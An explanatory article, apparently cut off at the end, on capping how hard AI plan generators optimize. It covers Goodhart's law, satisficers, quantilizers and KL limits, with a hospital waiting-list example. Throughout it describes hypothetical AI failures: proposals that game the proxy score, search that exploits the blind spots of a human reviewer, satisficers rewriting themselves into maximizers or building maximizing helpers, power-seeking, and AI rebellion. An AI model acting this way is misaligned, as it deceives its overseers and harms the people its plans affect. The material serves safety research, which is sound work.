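# Limiting how hard an AI plan generator searches, so that its proposals stay close to plans people would make

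## What it means to limit how hard a plan generator searches

A plan generator is an AI system that produces candidate plans and proposes one or more of them to people, such as hospital managers or city transport officials, who decide what to carry out. It ranks the candidates by a number it can compute, such as a forecast of cost or a prediction of how much the client will like the plan. This number, the proxy score, only approximates what people want.

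A plan generator searches harder when it considers more candidates or keeps a smaller fraction of them, those with the highest scores. Up to a point this gives better plans, but it also makes the winning plan more likely to be one that the scoring method overrates, because overrated plans rise to the top along with good ones. Designers can respond by improving the scoring method, or they can accept that it will stay imperfect and limit the search so that the proposals stay close to plans people would make.

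A hidden cost is a harm that the proxy score does not count. *New paper*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of work by its researcher Jessica Taylor, gives the example of a system whose task is to win money on the stock market, with no regard for whether it causes a crash. A person who sees a hidden cost can reject the plan. An embedded risk is harder to deal with because it is a hidden cost that the person choosing among the plans is unlikely to notice.

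### A hospital waiting list

Suppose a hospital asks a plan generator for ways to cut its waiting list. The proxy score is the average wait the hospital reports, with shorter waits scoring better. For illustration, suppose human planners given the same brief might write any of 10,000 plans, each equally likely. Most of these add weekend clinics, share patients out between surgeons or follow up missed appointments. Ten of them remove patients who still need treatment from the list. Those patients' waits no longer count towards the average, so the ten plans score better than the other 9,990. Each of the ten also describes the removals as a routine clean-up of records, which a busy manager would probably approve.

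The 10,000 plans and their probabilities make up the base distribution, which gives the probability that a trusted source, usually people or a model imitating them, would produce each plan. A plan is human-typical if the base distribution gives it a non-negligible probability. The bad plans also have small probabilities, since human planners sometimes come up with such plans.

A generator that picks one of the 10,000 plans at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of offering one that strikes patients off. If it picks only from the 1,000 best-scoring plans, the chance is 1 in 100. The chance rises to 1 in 10 if it picks from the top 100, and the outcome is certain if it picks from the top ten. A maximizer outputs the plan with the highest proxy score it can find, so it always offers one that strikes patients off.

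Having a person review the final plans may not solve this. The manager sees only the plans that survived the ranking, and if the ranking includes a prediction of her approval, the search may favour plans that she approves of by mistake. Eli, a forum commenter considering such a design, said it was still unsolved how to stop the planner from finding plans that exploit blind spots in its model of the human. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) cites a small real example, a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball without grasping it.

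### Goodhart's law for plans

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it in order to control something. The best-known version is from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) traces this history and formalizes the adage for a large set of "proposals", such as strategic plans. Each proposal's score is its true value plus an error, and someone keeps only the top-scoring fraction. The paper studies how the true value of the kept proposals changes as that fraction shrinks.

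For some kinds of error, but not all, selecting harder increases the share of the winning score that comes from error. People often state this as a general rule, but how strict a cap on search needs to be depends a good deal on the kind of error.

In the mild case, true values and errors are independent and both follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. Gao and colleagues derive a formula for this case in which each extra point of score adds, on average, a fixed amount of true value, equal to the variance of the true values divided by the sum of the variances of the true values and the errors. If the errors have a quarter of the variance of the true values, each extra point of score adds 0.8 points of true value, whether the plan is in the top tenth or the top millionth. The gap between score and true value keeps widening as scores rise, so the person should expect a plan to be worse than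 its score, but searching harder still finds better plans.

Errors can also be heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values turn up far more often than a bell curve would allow. A plan with an enormous score is then much more likely to be a middling plan with an enormous error than a superb plan with a modest one. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if such errors are independent of true value, and true value has a sufficiently lighter tail, raising the score threshold without limit brings the expected true value back to the average of the whole pool. In this case the error's share of the gain grows until it accounts for nearly all of it. In an example that El-Mhamdi and Hoang plot, the expected true value climbs at first, then drops sharply to that of a random pick.

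Both results assume that errors are independent of how good the plan is. That assumption fails in the hospital example, because striking a patient off both causes the harm and makes the average look better. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a worst case in which the errors have the heaviest tail among the worst proposals, and the expected true value falls without limit as selection becomes stricter. This doesn't show that real planning problems behave this way, but the hospital example shares its main feature, that large errors come with bad plans.

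*Embedded Agency* (2019), a long treatment of agents that are part of the world they act on, follows a taxonomy by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant that separates regressional Goodhart (the proxy is only an imperfect correlate of the goal) from extremal Goodhart, in which optimization pushes outside the range where the proxy and the goal were correlated at all. Typical outputs avoid the extremal problem, but optimizing too hard leads away from them. This is the main reason to expect that limiting how unusual plans can be might help.

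There is experimental evidence that searching harder can make the results worse. Gao and colleagues had one large model stand in for human judgement, trained smaller models to predict its ratings, and then selected text with increasing pressure on the small models' scores. The large model's ratings of the selected text rose at first and later fell. Normally distributed errors alone would never produce the fall, and Gao and colleagues expect extremal Goodhart to be mostly responsible. For example, longer answers might be better throughout the training data but not beyond it. Because the judge was a model, the experiment does not cover people's own mistakes in judging.

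### Measuring the strength of a search

Limiting how hard a plan generator searches requires a unit of measurement. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) proposed taking the fraction of all possibilities that are at least as good as the one achieved, then calculating the base-2 logarithm of one over that fraction. The result is in bits, and each added bit halves the fraction. Keeping the top 1 in 100 plans takes log2(100), or about 6.6 bits. In the hospital example, keeping the best 1,000 of the 10,000 plans takes 3.3 bits, keeping the best ten takes 10 bits, and keeping only the best plan takes 13.3. Each added bit doubles the chance of a plan that strikes patients off, until it is certain at 10 bits.

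A measure of optimization strength depends on the distribution used for comparison. A readable plan would be extremely rare among random strings of letters but ordinary among the plans hospital planners write. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a later review of such proposals, therefore assumes a default distribution of outcomes. For a plan generator, the natural default is the base distribution, so optimization strength means how far selection moves the output away from that distribution. A generator that imitates human planners perfectly has a strength of zero, even if the planners are very skilled.

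Bits in this sense suit a rule that keeps only a top slice of plans. For a generator that shifts its probabilities in other ways, the usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each plan, the probability that the generator gives it is divided by the probability that the base distribution gives it. The KL divergence is the average of the logarithms of these ratios, weighted by how often the generator produces each plan. Base-2 logarithms give the result in bits and natural logarithms give it in nats, where one nat is about 1.44 bits. A generator that matches the base distribution has a KL divergence of zero. One that draws evenly from the top 100 hospital plans has raised the chance of each from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, so every ratio is 100 and the divergence is 6.6 bits, the same figure as before. Because KL is an average, it can stay small while a few plans become much more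 likely. For example, raising the combined chance of the ten bad plans from 0.1% to 1%, and slightly lowering the chance of every other plan, gives a divergence of only about 0.02 bits.

A limit on the probability ratio of every plan is stricter than a limit on KL. KL is also a poor way to compare different kinds of search, because a limit that is sensible for one may be far too loose for another. Best-of-n sampling draws n candidates from the base distribution and keeps the one with the highest score. With n = 100, the formula that Gao and colleagues use gives a KL of 3.6 nats, or 5.2 bits. This is less than the 6.6 bits of a strict top-1-in-100 rule because the best of 100 draws often falls outside the top 1%. They also found that reinforcement learning, which trains the generator itself towards high scores, took far more KL than best-of-n both to improve the true score and to make it worse.

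### How much search is safe

Even a very high correlation between score and value does not show how hard a generator can safely search. Suppose the correlation is 0.99. If the errors follow a power law, a common heavy-tailed distribution, El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rule of thumb is that keeping less than about the top 14% of plans, only 2.8 bits of selection, can already be counter-productive. Their approximation for normal errors puts that threshold at around 1 in 50 billion, or some 35 bits. Ordinary testing would have a hard time distinguishing these cases, since they differ in rare plans that a modest sample will mostly miss.

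Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that developers of general-purpose AI need a principled limit on optimization. Because nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, developers should not plan on stopping just short of it. This is a reasonable argument for having a limit, but it gives little help in deciding where to set it.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, come closer to giving a number for the budget, though for language models and under simpler assumptions. In their model, true values are normally distributed, and the proxy score comes from a set of comparisons in which an annotator marks the better of two answers. The most that any selection can gain over the base distribution grows with the square root of the KL budget, so doubling the possible gain takes four times the KL. The comparisons also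 cap the gain, because beyond a certain budget they hold no more information to exploit. They recommend letting the budget grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so a thousand times more data justifies only about 10 more bits. The law fitted their experiments closely. But their assumptions don't fit a pool containing ten plans with huge, harmful errors, so for a hospital their budget would be a first guess at best.

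Improving the score that plans are judged by is an alternative to limiting the search, but *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a formal reason to doubt that this would work. The paper studies a very capable system that pursues a fixed objective defined over outcomes. It sets out conditions under which pursuing the objective ends in catastrophe unless the designer has supplied an impractically large amount of information about what people want. Under the same conditions, random or simple behaviour is safe. For example, a coding agent that maintains an energy grid's software would struggle even to get a change accepted if it acted at random. The paper also shows that constraining capability by the right amount gives results that are valuable as well as safe. But nobody knows what the right amount is, and the theorems concern an agent that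 acts, so the results may differ when a person reviews plans first.

### Where a cap can go

A designer can limit the search by setting a threshold for how good a plan must be. A satisficer accepts any plan whose score meets that threshold, such as an average wait of twelve weeks, and does not need to look for a better one.

A designer can instead limit how unusual a plan may be. A quantilizer ranks plans in a base distribution by proxy score and picks one at random from the top fraction q. Other designs subtract from the score a penalty that grows with the KL divergence from the base distribution.

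The limit can also apply to a plan's horizon or scope. The horizon is how many steps or how much time ahead the plan or its scoring extends, and the scope is the range of actions, resources and parts of the world the plan may involve. Such a limit can work without reference to the base distribution. If the hospital's generator may propose changes only to staff rotas and clinic hours, its plans cannot include removing patients from the list.

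## Accepting a good-enough plan instead of the best one

The idea of settling for a good-enough option comes from a theory about people. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon criticized economists' assumption that people work out the payoff of every available option and take the highest. He saw no evidence that people make such calculations in choices of any complexity. In his model, a person divides outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory ones, then looks for an option whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory. A person who examines options one at a time stops at the first satisfactory one. In 1956 Simon called this satisficing.

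Simon's main example is a house sale in which the seller regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. Any rational seller would prefer $25,000 to $16,000, but Simon pointed out that offers often arrive one at a time, so the seller has to take or refuse $16,000 without knowing whether a better offer will follow. Looking only for a good-enough option also takes much less work. Simon estimated that the next sixteen moves of a chess game could unfold in about 10^24 legal ways, and that a player looking only for a clearly winning line could examine fewer than 100 of them.

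Simon described accepting a good-enough option as a way to choose with limited knowledge and computing power, not as protection against a flawed score. Whether his rule also works as a limit on a plan generator depends on where the designer sets the threshold and how the generator picks among the plans that meet it.

### Setting the threshold

Simon's rule does not guarantee that a satisfactory option exists. He suggested that people who fail to find one either lower their standard, which he called the aspiration level, or look for options beyond those they have been considering. More persistent people rely more on widening the search. For a plan generator, lowering the standard ends the search sooner, but widening the search may lead to plans that people would rarely write.

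*Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) shows that a learner keeps exploring without settling on an option when its target is too high. The paper uses bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among a few options with uncertain payoffs. The learning rule values each option by multiplying the share of past trials spent on it by its surplus or shortfall relative to the target. If an option beats the target, repeating it raises its value, so the learner tends to stay with it. If every option falls short, repeating one lowers its value, so the learner moves on to another.

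The hospital example has a similar problem. Suppose that 500 of the 10,000 plans bring the average wait below twelve weeks, including the ten that strike patients off, but only those ten bring it below eight. If the target is eight weeks, a generator that draws plans at random until it finds an acceptable one will examine about 1,000 plans on average and always end with one that strikes patients off. A threshold only helps if honest plans can meet it, which the designer may not know in advance.

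A threshold can even be used to maximize. In an appendix, Simon shows that a house seller who knows the probabilities of future offers can calculate the acceptance price for each day that gives the highest expected sale price. That price equals what the seller could expect to get by waiting another day. So a designer who wants a cap has to set the threshold lower than the one that gives the best expected score.

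### Expected scores and bounded scores

Simon's rule requires every possible outcome of an option to be satisfactory. Later versions use probabilities, and it matters a lot whether the threshold applies to the average score or to the score of each outcome.

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, applied the threshold to the expected score in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, a short post from 2011. His example is an agent that scores outcomes by the number of paperclips and has a target of nine. It meets its target once it is 90% sure of having built ten, because the expected number is then nine. A commenter pointed out that a plan with a 1 in 10^100 chance of producing 10^101 paperclips also meets the target, since its expected number is ten, though it almost certainly produces nothing.

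A bounded utility function deals with that gamble by capping the score of any outcome. If the cap is reached at nine paperclips, the gamble scores almost nothing, while a plan certain to make nine scores nine. *Quantifying Bounded Rationality* (2025) formalizes Simon's aspiration level with a simpler function, which equals 1 above a reference point and 0 at or below it, and encodes it in Lean 4, a language for computer-checked proofs. The average of this function is the probability of exceeding the reference point, so a system that maximizes the average picks the plan most likely to be good enough.

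A system with a bounded score is still a maximizer, as Armstrong notes. A 99.99% chance of success scores higher than a 99.9% chance, so the system can always gain by making more certain that it has succeeded. Armstrong's example is an agent that obsessively counts the paperclips it already has. The usual theoretical arguments about AI systems seeking power also still apply. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), for instance, assumes an agent that maximizes expected utility, and notes that this is compatible with any ranking of final outcomes. That includes a ranking in which everything above nine paperclips is equally good.

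In the hospital example, a generator with a bounded score would rank plans by their probability of bringing the reported wait below twelve weeks. Weekend clinics may fail if staff are ill or demand rises. Striking patients off the list would almost certainly work, so the generator may well propose it even though the target is modest. A bounded score reduces the incentive to seek extreme results, but in this example a harmful plan can meet the target without one.

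### Risk-averse AIs

Forethought, a research organization, has proposed a related design in which developers train AI systems to be averse to risk. The systems would have diminishing marginal utility, meaning that each extra unit of resources is worth less to them than the one before. Forethought stresses that such systems can still maximize expected utility. It wants to protect against a system whose goals turn out to differ from its developers', by making rebellion a worse bet for the system than a modest, reliable payment.

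Suppose a system values x units of resources at x/(x+1), an example of a bounded utility given by one of Armstrong's commenters. A guaranteed nine units are worth 0.9. A successful rebellion that brings almost unlimited resources is worth just under 1, and a failed one is worth nothing. The system therefore prefers the nine units unless it thinks the rebellion has more than about a 90% chance of succeeding. If value instead grew in proportion to resources, a tiny chance of success would be enough for the system to prefer rebellion.

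Forethought accepts that the condition will not hold for AI systems powerful enough to rebel with near-certain success, so the idea would not work for them, but it expects the condition to hold for earlier, weaker systems. One reader objected that this would remove the warning shots, since a system would rebel only when nobody could stop it. The reply was that a system that accepted payment for showing it was misaligned would give a similar warning without the damage. That seems reasonable if people take the evidence seriously, though a confession may well persuade fewer people than a failed rebellion.

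Risk aversion does little about hidden harms in proposed plans. It lowers the rank of plans with a large upside and a real chance of failure, but both are measured by the proxy score. For example, removing patients from the waiting list is a low-risk plan by that measure.

### Choosing among acceptable plans

A generator that accepts plans above a threshold expected score still needs a way to choose among them. Simon noticed the same problem in chess, where a player who sees a forced mate usually plays it without checking for others. When there are several, he thought it very hard to predict which one the player would choose, because no theory predicts the order in which people examine moves. A house sale avoids this problem only because the offers arrive in a definite order.

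Armstrong came to regard this as a worse problem than the one in his 2011 post. A satisficer's threshold doesn't restrict it to the minimum required, although people imagine it will do only that. He describes an agent that can meet its target by pressing a button that makes one paperclip. The agent could just press the button, but it would meet the target equally well if it first sent out a machine to turn the universe into cream cheese.

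So where the candidate plans come from and the order in which they are checked matter more than the threshold. If the hospital's generator draws plans one at a time from the base distribution and stops at the first that meets the twelve-week target, it examines 20 plans on average and has a 2% chance of offering one that strikes patients off. It is as likely to produce any given plan as a quantilizer that keeps the top 5%. With the same target, a generator that improves a plan step by step until the forecast is as low as possible, and only then checks it against the target, behaves exactly like a maximizer.

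### Would a satisficer turn itself into a maximizer?

Armstrong's post is about agents that can rewrite their own programs. A maximizer always chooses the action with the highest expected number of paperclips, and a satisficer sometimes doesn't, so turning a satisficer into a maximizer never lowers the expected number. Suppose a satisficer has found a complicated strategy that reaches its target of nine. It could also reach the target by turning itself into a maximizer, which would then carry out the strategy. If rewriting itself is simple, this is the easier way to meet the target. Armstrong concludes that, without very careful rules against this, people should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximizers. He makes an exception for cases in which other agents penalize maximizers.

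A plan generator that only makes proposals might do the equivalent by proposing that someone build a maximizer. The hospital might get a plan to install software that drives the reported wait as low as possible, instead of a plan for more clinics. One commenter thought this was the real problem, because building a maximizing helper is often a simple way to meet a target and the helper may carry on working afterwards. (A quantilizer would be unlikely to propose this, because people rarely write such plans.)

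Several commenters asked why an agent that already expects to meet its target would change anything. The reply was that becoming a maximizer is also an action that meets the target. This shows only that a satisficer might rewrite itself, so "want" is too strong a word in Armstrong's title. His conclusion depends on the satisficer tending to pick whichever acceptable plan is easiest. That seems plausible for a system with limited computing power, but it isn't part of the definition of a satisficer.

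A commenter called BruceyB then gave an example in which a satisficer has to become a maximizer to meet its target. Sally, a satisficer with a target of nine paperclips, appears on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, which she can refuse to get ten instead. Sally knows that as a satisficer she would accept the nine, so she expects an average of 8.5, which is below her target. As a maximizer she would refuse them and expect an average of nine, which meets it.

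Armstrong liked the example and added it to his post, but it depends on the target being higher than 8.5, when the best possible average is nine. With a target of eight, Sally has no reason to change. She also wouldn't need to rewrite herself if she could decide before the show to refuse the nine paperclips and stick to that. Armstrong answered that a satisficer that chooses whole strategies in this way would already behave as a maximizer in many situations. Another commenter replied that where several strategies exceed the target, such an agent can still choose between them by its original rule. The example shows at most that a very ambitious target makes a satisficer behave like a maximizer.

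Requiring the agent to keep meeting its target in the future does not work either. One commenter replied that once the agent's expected score was high enough, it could blind itself or turn itself off. It would then receive no new information that could lower the score.

Another commenter proposed a more promising fix, giving the target an upper limit. Suppose the agent gets a utility of 1 if the expected number of paperclips is between eight and eleven, and 0 otherwise. This agent would strictly prefer not to become a paperclip maximizer, because a maximizer would push the expected number far above eleven. Armstrong replied that he and the commenter were defining "satisficer" differently, and that an agent with this utility was already a maximizer. He may be right about the terminology, but an upper limit, unlike a lower one, removes the agent's reason to become a paperclip maximizer. In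 2017 Armstrong published a post on agents that don't become maximizers.

### Aiming for a target

Jobst Heitzig and others in the SatisfIA project have developed designs in which the agent aims for a particular expected value, which they call an aspiration, instead of a minimum. An agent with an aspiration of nine paperclips tries to make the expected number exactly nine, so making more is as much of a failure as making fewer.

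The main difficulty is working out what to aim for after each step. One of the project's examples is a household robot that goes out to get apples and has a target of 2.5 on average. The robot can walk to the market, take public transport, which gets it there in time two times out of three, or stay at home. At the market it can buy three apples or six. Using its model of the world, the robot calculates the lowest and highest averages that each action allows:

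| Action | Lowest average | Highest average |
|---|---|---|
| Walk | 3 | 6 |
| Take public transport | 2 | 4 |
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 |

Public transport is the only action whose range, two to four, includes the target of 2.5, so the robot can choose it. The target is a quarter of the way along that range. If the robot reaches the market, where the range is three to six, it sets a new target a quarter of the way along, at 3.75. It then buys three apples with 75% probability and six with 25% probability. It reaches the market only two times out of three, so the average over all trips is 2.5.

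If the world model is correct and the initial target lies between the lowest and highest averages that the agent could achieve, the expected total is guaranteed to equal the target. The proof works backwards from the final step. At each step, the agent chooses its probabilities so that the targets for its possible actions average to the current target, and moving to the same relative position in the next range preserves that average.

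A guarantee that an agent will meet its target on average does not constrain individual outcomes, because the agent can meet the target by choosing at random, with the right probabilities, between maximizing and minimizing. SatisfIA's researchers give the example of an agent that has to restore the global mean temperature to its pre-industrial level and randomizes between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. Their algorithm looks for intermediate actions instead, and they propose choosing between these using safety criteria, such as how much an action changes the world. But if the agent picks an action whose range does not include the target, it acts as a maximizer or a minimizer from then on. The researchers have also left open how to stop an agent from causing other systems to maximize.

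The difference between averages and single outcomes matters especially when a person sees only one plan. A hospital's plan generator that aims for an expected wait of twelve weeks could choose at random, with equal odds, between striking patients off the waiting list and changing nothing. The manager would then see the harmful plan half the time, and she could not tell from it that the average had been on target.

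*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024), a paper from the project, extends the approach to several measures at once, which might exclude some harmful plans. For example, a target for the number of patients treated would count against striking people off. Armstrong's commenters had argued about a similar idea. One thought that the more things an agent has to satisfy, the harder it becomes to neglect the things its designers forgot, since many of them go together. Another pointed out that two thresholds can be combined into one by calculating how far each score exceeds its threshold and requiring the smaller result to be positive. Both points seem right. Combining the thresholds doesn't change which harms they cover, and more measures help only if they track the harm in question.

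### Experiments with learning agents

An intern supervised by Heitzig spent two months adapting Q-learning to aspirations. A Q-learning system learns by trial and error to estimate the total reward each action leads to, and it normally chooses the action with the highest estimate.

The simplest of the new versions always aimed for a fixed position between the worst available action (0) and the best (1), for example halfway. In a bandit problem, total reward rose in proportion to that position, as expected. In a boat-racing game on a small grid, the relationship looked quadratic. In a small constructed example, total reward was 20 times the square of the position, so aiming halfway gave 5 out of a possible 20. A designer who sets the position to 0.9 therefore can't tell in advance how close the agent will come to maximizing reward.

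Other versions aimed directly at a total reward and updated the target along the way. Subtracting the reward already received can leave a target that the agent has no way to meet. In one example, an agent aiming for 10 received either 15 at once, with no way to get rid of the excess, or a total of exactly 10, for an average of 12.5. Keeping the target at the same relative position in the next range of possible totals avoids this problem in theory. In the experiments, it was less stable than subtraction because it needs accurate estimates of the lowest and highest possible totals. Ordinary Q-learning can work even when its estimates are badly wrong in size, because it only has to identify the best action.

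Early in training, the estimates were too low, so the agent took the highest-reward actions at the start of each episode and overshot every target. It later learned to avoid reward towards the end of the episode, which brought the average back to roughly the right level. Training the range estimates separately helped. After a million steps, relative positioning matched subtraction in the bandit problem and the boat race, but the results stayed poor in a task where the agent had to find its way out of an empty room.

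This was the intern's first project in reinforcement learning, and better training methods might fix some of these problems. Still, the agent maximized early in each episode because it underestimated what was possible, and this matters for safety. A plan generator that underestimates what its plans can achieve might make the same mistake, and a correct average at the end would hide it. Heitzig's group later moved from learning to planning with a world model that they assume is accurate. This avoids the problem in theory, but leaves open how the method would perform with a model that contains errors.

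### What a threshold allows when people don't supply the plans

If a threshold does not determine which acceptable plan the generator offers, the generator could choose among them at random, but Alexander Turner's work suggests that this has a bias of its own. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) starts with a situation from the video game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can end up with either a cherry or an apple. If the three outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order, a maximizer chooses death in two of the six possible orders and survival in the other four, because more outcomes are available to a living Pac-Man.

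The general result applies to retargetable decision procedures, which can be redirected from one set of outcomes to another by changing their settings, such as the utilities. Suppose that, for every setting that favours outcomes in set A, there are n ways of shuffling the setting so that it favours set B, and no two settings lead to the same shuffled one. Then, among all the shuffled versions of any setting, at least n times as many favour B as favour A. The value of n is two for Pac-Man and four for the opening move of another game, *Montezuma's Revenge*, where there are four moves other than going down. Turner and Tadepalli use "power" to mean the ability to reach many different outcomes, so in their sense a retargetable procedure tends to seek power under most of its settings.

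The result also covers satisficers that choose at random among acceptable options, which Turner had discussed in a 2021 post called *Satisficers Tend To Seek Power*. With a threshold of 5, two of Pac-Man's three outcomes are acceptable. In two of the six orders, death is unacceptable and he always survives. In the other four, death is acceptable and he has a 50% chance of surviving, so death is never more likely than survival. A quantilizer with a uniform base distribution over the outcomes behaves the same way if it keeps the top two-thirds, and it becomes a maximizer if it keeps the top third. Averaged over the six orders, the chance of survival is two-thirds in all these cases, the same as if he picked an outcome at random.

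This result holds for most settings, counting each shuffled version equally. Designers don't choose objectives by shuffling, so a hospital's objective might be one of the exceptions. A plan generator proposes plans but doesn't carry them out, so seeking power here would mean proposing plans that gather budgets, staff or authority because these help meet almost any target. The result is still a reason to doubt that a threshold or a top-fraction rule is enough by itself. If the generator gives equal weight to every plan it could construct, the most numerous kinds of plan will tend to dominate the acceptable ones. The argument does not carry over to a generator that draws its candidates from the plans people would write, because swapping the scores of two plans doesn't change how often people would propose them.

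## Sampling from the top fraction of human-like plans

A threshold for acceptable plans doesn't specify where the candidates come from or how the generator picks among them. A quantilizer specifies both by picking at random from the top fraction q of the base distribution. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed it in *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization*, a paper for the 2016 AAAI workshop *AI, Ethics, and Society*.

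The value of q sets how far the generator may depart from what people would do. At q = 1 it keeps every plan and imitates the base distribution. In the limit as q shrinks towards zero, it always offers the best-scoring plan that people might write, so it maximizes over human plans but not over every plan a computer could construct.

### How a quantilizer picks a plan

When all plans are equally likely, as in the hospital example, keeping the top 10% means keeping the best tenth of the list. When some plans are more likely than others, q is a share of the probability. We can picture the plans laid along a one-metre line from the best score to the worst. Each plan takes up a length proportional to its base probability, so a plan that 5% of planners would write takes up five centimetres. The quantilizer picks a random point in the first q metres and returns the plan there.

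Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, writes D(a) for the base probability of a plan a and Q(a) for the probability that the quantilizer offers it. For plans above the cut-off, Q(a) = D(a)/q. The plan that straddles the cut-off gets the remaining probability, and plans below it get none.

Suppose that half of all planners would hire temporary staff, 30% would share patients out between surgeons, 15% would add weekend clinics and 5% would send reminders by text message, and that the scores rise in that order. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 samples from the top-scoring 10% of these plans, so it proposes the reminders half the time (0.05/0.1 = 0.5). The other half of the time it proposes weekend clinics, which fill the remaining 5%.

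In Carey's version, plans with the same score can go in any order. Turner and Tadepalli instead divide the remaining probability among the plans that tie at the cut-off, in proportion to their base probabilities. The choice doesn't affect the guarantee, though it can affect how often a harmful plan is sampled.

Nobody can write out and score every plan a hospital planner might think of, so a real system would work from a sample. It might draw 1,000 plans from a model that imitates human planners, score them, keep the ten best and offer one of the ten at random. This approximates a quantilizer with q = 0.01. Drawing 100,000 plans and keeping the best 1,000 approximates the same quantilizer more accurately, so considering more candidates doesn't strengthen the search as long as the fraction kept stays the same.

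Another method is to start with a generative model, which produces new examples resembling those it learned from, and ask it only for plans that score above the cut-off. This is called *conditioning*, and *Quantilizers and Generative Models* describes it as a natural way to build a quantilizer. It gives the same distribution as a quantilizer because it removes the plans below the cut-off and divides each remaining plan's probability by the total probability of those that remain, which is q.

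Carey notes that Mishra, Abbeel and Mordatch independently arrived at quantilization in 2017 as a way to plan with a learned model of the world. They scored each plan by the model's forecast of how well it would go, so quantilization limited how far the planner could exploit errors in the forecast. They didn't analyse in much detail why it worked.

### The bound on hidden costs

The line also shows why quantilizing is safer than maximizing. Each plan a takes up a stretch of length D(a), and the random point falls somewhere in the first q metres, so the chance of picking that plan is at most D(a)/q. A quantilizer therefore makes no plan more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the base distribution.

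Suppose that each plan does some hidden harm c(a), which is zero or more. The quantilizer's expected hidden harm is the sum of Q(a)c(a) over all plans. Since Q(a) is never more than D(a)/q, this sum is at most 1/q times the expected hidden harm of the base distribution. So a quantilizer with q = 0.1 does at most 10 times as much hidden harm, on average, as the base distribution, and one with q = 0.01 does at most 100 times as much, as MIRI explains.

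The proof assumes nothing about the proxy score, so the bound holds even if the score is wrong in the most damaging way possible. In models of Goodhart's law, by contrast, the safe amount of selection depends on whether the score's errors have heavy tails and whether they are independent of a plan's true value.

Suppose each of the hospital's ten harmful plans deprives 40 patients of treatment they need, and the other 9,990 plans have no hidden cost. Human planners then harm 0.04 patients per plan on average, and the bound gives these limits for a quantilizer:

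| q | Plans kept | Highest chance of a plan that strikes patients off | Highest expected number of patients harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.4 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 1 in 10 | 4 |
| 0.001 | 10 | certain | 40 |

The hospital's generator reaches these limits only because the ten harmful plans score higher than all the others. If they scored in the bottom half, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would never propose one. The bound is uninformative at very small values of q. At q = 0.0001, for example, it is 400 patients harmed, although no plan harms more than 40.

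A manager could choose q based on the risk she is willing to take. If she accepts a 1 in 50 chance of a plan that strikes patients off, and the base rate is 1 in 1,000, she can allow a 20-fold increase. So q must be at least 0.05, which means choosing among the best 500 plans. But she would have to estimate the base rate from real plans. If reviewers read 300 and found nothing harmful, they could be 95% confident only that the rate was below about 1 in 100. With q = 0.05, the chance of a harmful plan could then be as high as about 1 in 5. The reviewers would also need to be able to recognize the harm.

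The bound applies to whole classes of plans as well as to single ones. If 1 in 1,000 human plans strikes patients off in some way, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 offers such a plan at most 1 time in 100. A system can't raise this limit by rewording one harmful plan thousands of times, because all the versions share the probability that people give to that kind of plan. Rewordings could fill the top fraction if the generator instead wrote its own list of plans and picked from it at random.

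The bound is on average harm, so one rare disaster can account for most of it. Suppose one more of the 10,000 plans would cause the region's only emergency department to close and harm 5,000 patients, and nobody would notice in advance. Human planners would then harm 0.54 patients per plan on average, and a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could harm up to 54. MIRI mentions a related weakness, identified by Taylor: quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. They also behave poorly in repeated games, where the agent makes many choices in sequence.

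### Delegating to a maximizer

The bound is also relevant to the worry that a satisficer might turn itself into a maximizer or propose that someone build one. MIRI argues that maximizing can be a very effective way to satisfice without being an effective way to quantilize. If only 1 in 10,000 human planners would suggest installing software that drives the reported wait as low as possible, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 will propose that plan at most 1 time in 1,000, however high it scores.

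MIRI applies the same reasoning to other strange shortcuts. A system asked to cure cancer might find that it can reduce cancer rates by making some other terminal illness more common. If people would almost never do this, a quantilizer is unlikely to do it either. The same goes for strategies that involve seizing control of resources.

All of this depends on people rarely proposing such things, and they may come to propose delegation more often. Suppose 1 hospital plan in 20 recommended handing patient scheduling to a supplier's optimization program. A quantilizer with q = 0.05 could then recommend the program every time. The bound would still hold, but the base distribution would already contain the danger it was supposed to exclude.

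### Why no other rule has a better guarantee

Taylor also proved that quantilizing gives the highest possible score for a given limit on risk. Suppose a designer knows only that hidden costs are never negative and that human plans have an expected hidden cost of at most k. The designer's rule for choosing plans is tested against an adversary who knows the rule and can distribute the hidden costs in any way consistent with those two facts.

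The adversary puts all the hidden cost on the plan whose probability the rule raises by the largest factor, t. If that plan's base probability is D(a), its cost can be k/D(a) without raising the average for human plans above k. The rule makes the plan t times as likely, so the expected hidden cost becomes t times k. The rule's guarantee therefore depends only on t.

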